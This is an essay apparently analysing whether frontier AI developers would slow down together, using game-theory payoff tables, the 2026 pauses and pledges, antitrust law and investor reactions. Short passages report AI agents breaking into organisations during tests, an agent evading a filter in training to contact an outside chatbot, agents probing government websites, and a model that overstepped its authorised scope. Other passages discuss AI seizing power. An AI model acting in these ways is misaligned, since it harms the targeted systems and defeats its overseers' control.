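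Coxon's influence may also have been replaceable. If safety groups were ready to publicise the next striking resignation, somebody else might have started the same public argument a few weeks later. An employee should give the possibility of a replacement the same weight when judging the good she does as when judging the harm.

Coxon didn't think he had achieved enough. He told the Stanford audience that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind" (Grayson, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, 2026). About ten weeks after he resigned, Anthropic completed a record stock market listing, while he stood outside its headquarters talking to protesters. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he has since decided that only political action will slow the companies down, and that organising nationally works better than protesting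 against one company.

He also told his audience at Stanford that frontier developers only "give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse. He offered no proof, but if he is right that companies fear a mass departure enough to change what they say, their employees have some power and might be able to demand an actual slowdown. There is no clear sign that many people followed Coxon out of Anthropic.

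Earlier departures had different effects. Geoffrey Hinton was already famous when he left Google in 2023, and he used his freedom to warn the public. Within days of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and Piper's reporting, the company changed how it treated former staff. That is a smaller result than a worldwide debate, but much easier to trace to its causes. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the industry kept his skills, and Amodei's departure from OpenAI led to another frontier developer. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably left with vested shares.

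### When a whole company refuses

A company that stops building frontier AI withdraws far more work than one engineer does, but its staff may do the same work elsewhere. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would hire many of its researchers, its customers would need another chatbot, and cloud providers would rent its computing power to somebody else. If it stayed open, it could prevent some of this by paying its researchers to work on safety for as long as it had the money.

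The effect on timing depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops. If the rival continues at the same speed, this delays the next level of capability by six months. If the rival hires the leader's engineers and catches up in four months, the delay is four months. A company in third place causes no such delay by stopping, though it may still ease the pressure on the other two, as it would in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

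In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned, which led Google not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

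## Would developers slow down if their rivals did?

If every frontier developer slowed down together, customers and investors couldn't switch to another one the way the Pentagon did after Google left Project Maven. A joint slowdown would therefore test whether competition is the reason developers keep going.

Nobody has cleanly tested whether developers would slow down if their rivals did, because the leading ones have never all slowed down at once in a way that outsiders could check. The closest case came in 2026, when several developers paused parts of their work and some said they would do more if others joined them.

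### When a promise is enough

In the earlier example of companies A and B, racing alone was worth 4, and each company did better by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a company that wins carelessly also suffers from any accident it causes. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
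| **A races** | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The companies are now in an assurance game. A does better by slowing down if B slows down, and by racing if B races. Its choice therefore depends on p, the probability that B will slow down:

- Slowing down is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.
- Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p.

Slowing down is better when p, the chance that the rival slows down, is above two thirds. A company that puts this chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both slow down. If an inspection or a public commitment raises its estimate to 70%, it will slow down without any penalty or reward.

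Trust makes no difference if both sides would rather race than slow down together. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, led to a discussion of this case, which game theorists call deadlock. It can arise when the chance of disaster is very low and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

Another LessWrong post, *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, argues that no rational actor would pause, however dangerous superintelligence might be. One of its reasons is that the contest will end. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a company that breaks an agreement gains one point immediately but loses one in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. The company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least one half. If the first superintelligence settles the contest for good, there are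 no later rounds in which the rival can punish the company for breaking the agreement.

This is a serious objection to agreements that rely on retaliation. But cooperation in an assurance game doesn't depend on retaliation, because slowing down is the better choice even in the last round if the other side does the same. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a company or country would gain by racing alone.

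### The argument that racing serves nobody

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the gain from racing is smaller than people think. They write mainly about states but mean their argument to apply to any major developer. Those who favour racing assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race increases several dangers at once. AI might seize power, a malicious group might misuse it, or a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting it first. Rapid change might also make societies collapse, or people might gradually hand control to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only one of these. If each of the five independently had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%, and removing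 one danger would lower it only to about 11%.

A race also weakens safety research. A test for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

Winning the race may also bring less power than expected. A slight lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The winner would also fail to dominate anyone if AI improved itself so quickly that people lost control of it.

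Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an assurance game, in which holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the one-third is an illustration. The order changes decisively only in the last row. In the row above it, holding back is never better than racing, and is as good only if the rival is certain to hold back. A reader who accepts all the claims about the dangers but doubts that cooperation brings much extra benefit could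 therefore still prefer to race.

They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. This argument is a good reply to a government that treats a race as inevitable before one has begun, but it is less useful to a company whose competitors are already releasing a new model every few months.

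### The Leuven model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate when a pause is in a country's own interest. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

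In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. The result depends on four parameters:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leading state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
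- **The cost of uncontrolled AI (C)** is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is low if even a small lead nearly settles the race.

For two states that are level, their formulas give the following thresholds for C.

| | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
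| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony.

The remaining outcome, Subversion, can happen only if one state is ahead. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, with W and σ as in the first row. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, so it can pause and still be likely to win. But the other state then races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

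When W is 1, a C of 1.6 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than a rival's victory would put C well above 8.9 and should pause regardless of what the rival does. A government that considers defeat almost as bad as extinction would race.

The thresholds are probably too low, because the model assumes that pausing makes AI perfectly safe. A real pause gives researchers more time to work on safety, but they may not succeed. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once.

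Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more cautious. It treats whether the conditions for a pause currently hold as a separate question.

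### From a pledge to an offer

The table classifies the main decisions and appeals of 2026 by whether they depended on rivals and whether an incident prompted them.

| 2026 | What happened | Did it depend on rivals? | Did an incident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause | Yes | None known |
| June | Anthropic said it would pause if others verifiably did | Yes | None known |
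| July | Employees asked for a way to slow AI down | Yes | Not directly |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training | No | Yes |
| August | Anthropic paused some riskier training | No | Probably |
| September | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators | No | Partly |
| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | No | Yes |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No, poor test results did |
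| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | No | No, according to Amodei |

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because this condition depends on Anthropic's lead over competitors rather than on how dangerous its model is, the change is strong evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise.

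*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead.

A company in an assurance game would make this offer, but a company that never wanted to pause could also make it with little risk that anyone would accept, because Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause were demanding. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped.

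The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

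The letter asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Reece (2026) quotes a passage that includes the phrase "the option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The letter shows that many employees wanted a joint slowdown to be possible, but signing it didn't commit them or their companies to anything.

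### The summer pauses

By then OpenAI had already paused some training. Altman told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

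Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull in August to a motor race behind a safety car, when drivers may not overtake. He added that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. They kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its own pause, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

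Developers had trained these models earlier, so the releases don't prove that the pauses were empty. But there is no public sign that anyone slowed down because OpenAI had. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had begun, so rivals couldn't have responded from the start. If OpenAI had wanted them to join in, it could have announced the pause in advance and said what would make the pause continue.

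### September's promises

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

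His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

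The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators, the step that would set it back least in the race. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Siegler notes that in July Hassabis had proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

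Altman's promise is the best example of one developer matching another's restraint. It gives some support to Amodei's "Race to the Top", but evaluators don't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Amodei's promise was limited enough to allow the Anthropic release, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

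OpenAI made a larger sacrifice that month, saying by 25 September that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News agencies gave two explanations, neither of which involves a promise from a rival. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past a filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

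OpenAI later said that this pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November suggests that it had resumed at least part of the work within eight weeks.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision was also unilateral, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason for it, since customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't allowed.

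### A delay that no incident forced

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had decided to require higher alignment and security standards before starting. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

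Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. Anthropic didn't make the delay depend on its rivals, and promised to extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. But smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the lost time. Mowshowitz criticises Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, six weeks of extra care may achieve little.

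His proposals for federal legislation suggest that Anthropic might slow down considerably more if its rivals had to do the same. According to UA.News, he wants an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though the two rules may not cover exactly the same work.

Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If a developer falls behind by the full length of its pause, and everyone progresses at that rate, the cost grows quickly:

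| Length of pause | How much shorter its models' tasks are than a rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 21% |
| 6 months | 65% |
| 1 year | 88% |

Developers have shown they can bear the losses in the first two rows, but none has taken on the others alone. Amodei wants every developer to slow down but rejects a complete halt.

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards worked before moving to the next level. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. UA.News points out that they didn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

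### The law against agreeing to pause

Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

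Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that would harm people outside the industry, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

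A developer that pauses alone is safe under antitrust law, because it hasn't agreed to anything. But if developers sign a contract, notify one another, inspect one another and punish cheating, each step helps to prove that they made an illegal agreement. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the arrangements that would give developers in an assurance game the confidence to pause.

On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The lawmakers' support doesn't protect developers from a federal lawsuit. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because they wouldn't be conspiring if they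 were obeying a law.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause, but companies could also be using it as an excuse. If Congress permitted a joint pause and they still didn't agree to one, antitrust law could no longer be the reason.

### What investors will accept

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market listing, which had raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. They should have fallen if investors had thought the delay would badly damage the company. But a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

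Developers may have financial reasons to slow down if their rivals did. Each new model costs more than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily if developers don't have to keep spending billions to compete. A joint slowdown could then be good for business as well as safety, but the business benefit would make antitrust authorities suspicious. Suppliers have the opposite interest. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the call for a slowdown, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

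Investors have so far faced only short delays. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a delay beyond January could affect Anthropic's results in the second half of 2027. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long pause across the industry would worry many people who have never bought shares in an AI company.

### Checking that rivals have stopped

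Companies in the assurance game need to know what their rivals are doing. Inspectors could watch the very large computing centres that frontier training currently requires, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that more efficient algorithms could make training harder to detect. A company may also fear that inspectors will learn its secrets.

Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could check whether a company had postponed a training run and how much work it was doing through smaller experiments. Companies would still have to agree on what counts as slowing down. OpenAI proposes to track progress by publishing how accurately its models predict the next piece of text, a measure called perplexity. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results difficult to compare.

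### Washington and Beijing

The US government could solve the antitrust problem by law, but Trump has shown little interest in a compulsory slowdown. By 14 September he had rejected Amodei's call for guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not enforceable in court.

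American developers often give China as a reason not to stop, but the evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American companies and officials may be responding partly to a race that hasn't started but that their own statements could start.

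In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither agreed to slow development. Amodei supports talks with China but also wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. The restrictions would preserve the American lead, which might make the United States more willing to pause. In the Leuven model, however, a country that is well behind is more tempted to keep racing while the leader waits.

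### The biologists who paused

Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that most of the work resume under safety rules.

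These biologists were competing too, since the first to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. But they worked mainly at universities, where a delay of several months didn't risk bankrupting their employers, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. The biologists had paused only some kinds of experiment and could do other research in the meantime. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, could also withhold money from anyone who broke the rules it issued in 1976. A frontier AI developer that paused for several months would still owe billions of dollars for computing power, and no American agency has comparable control over its funding.
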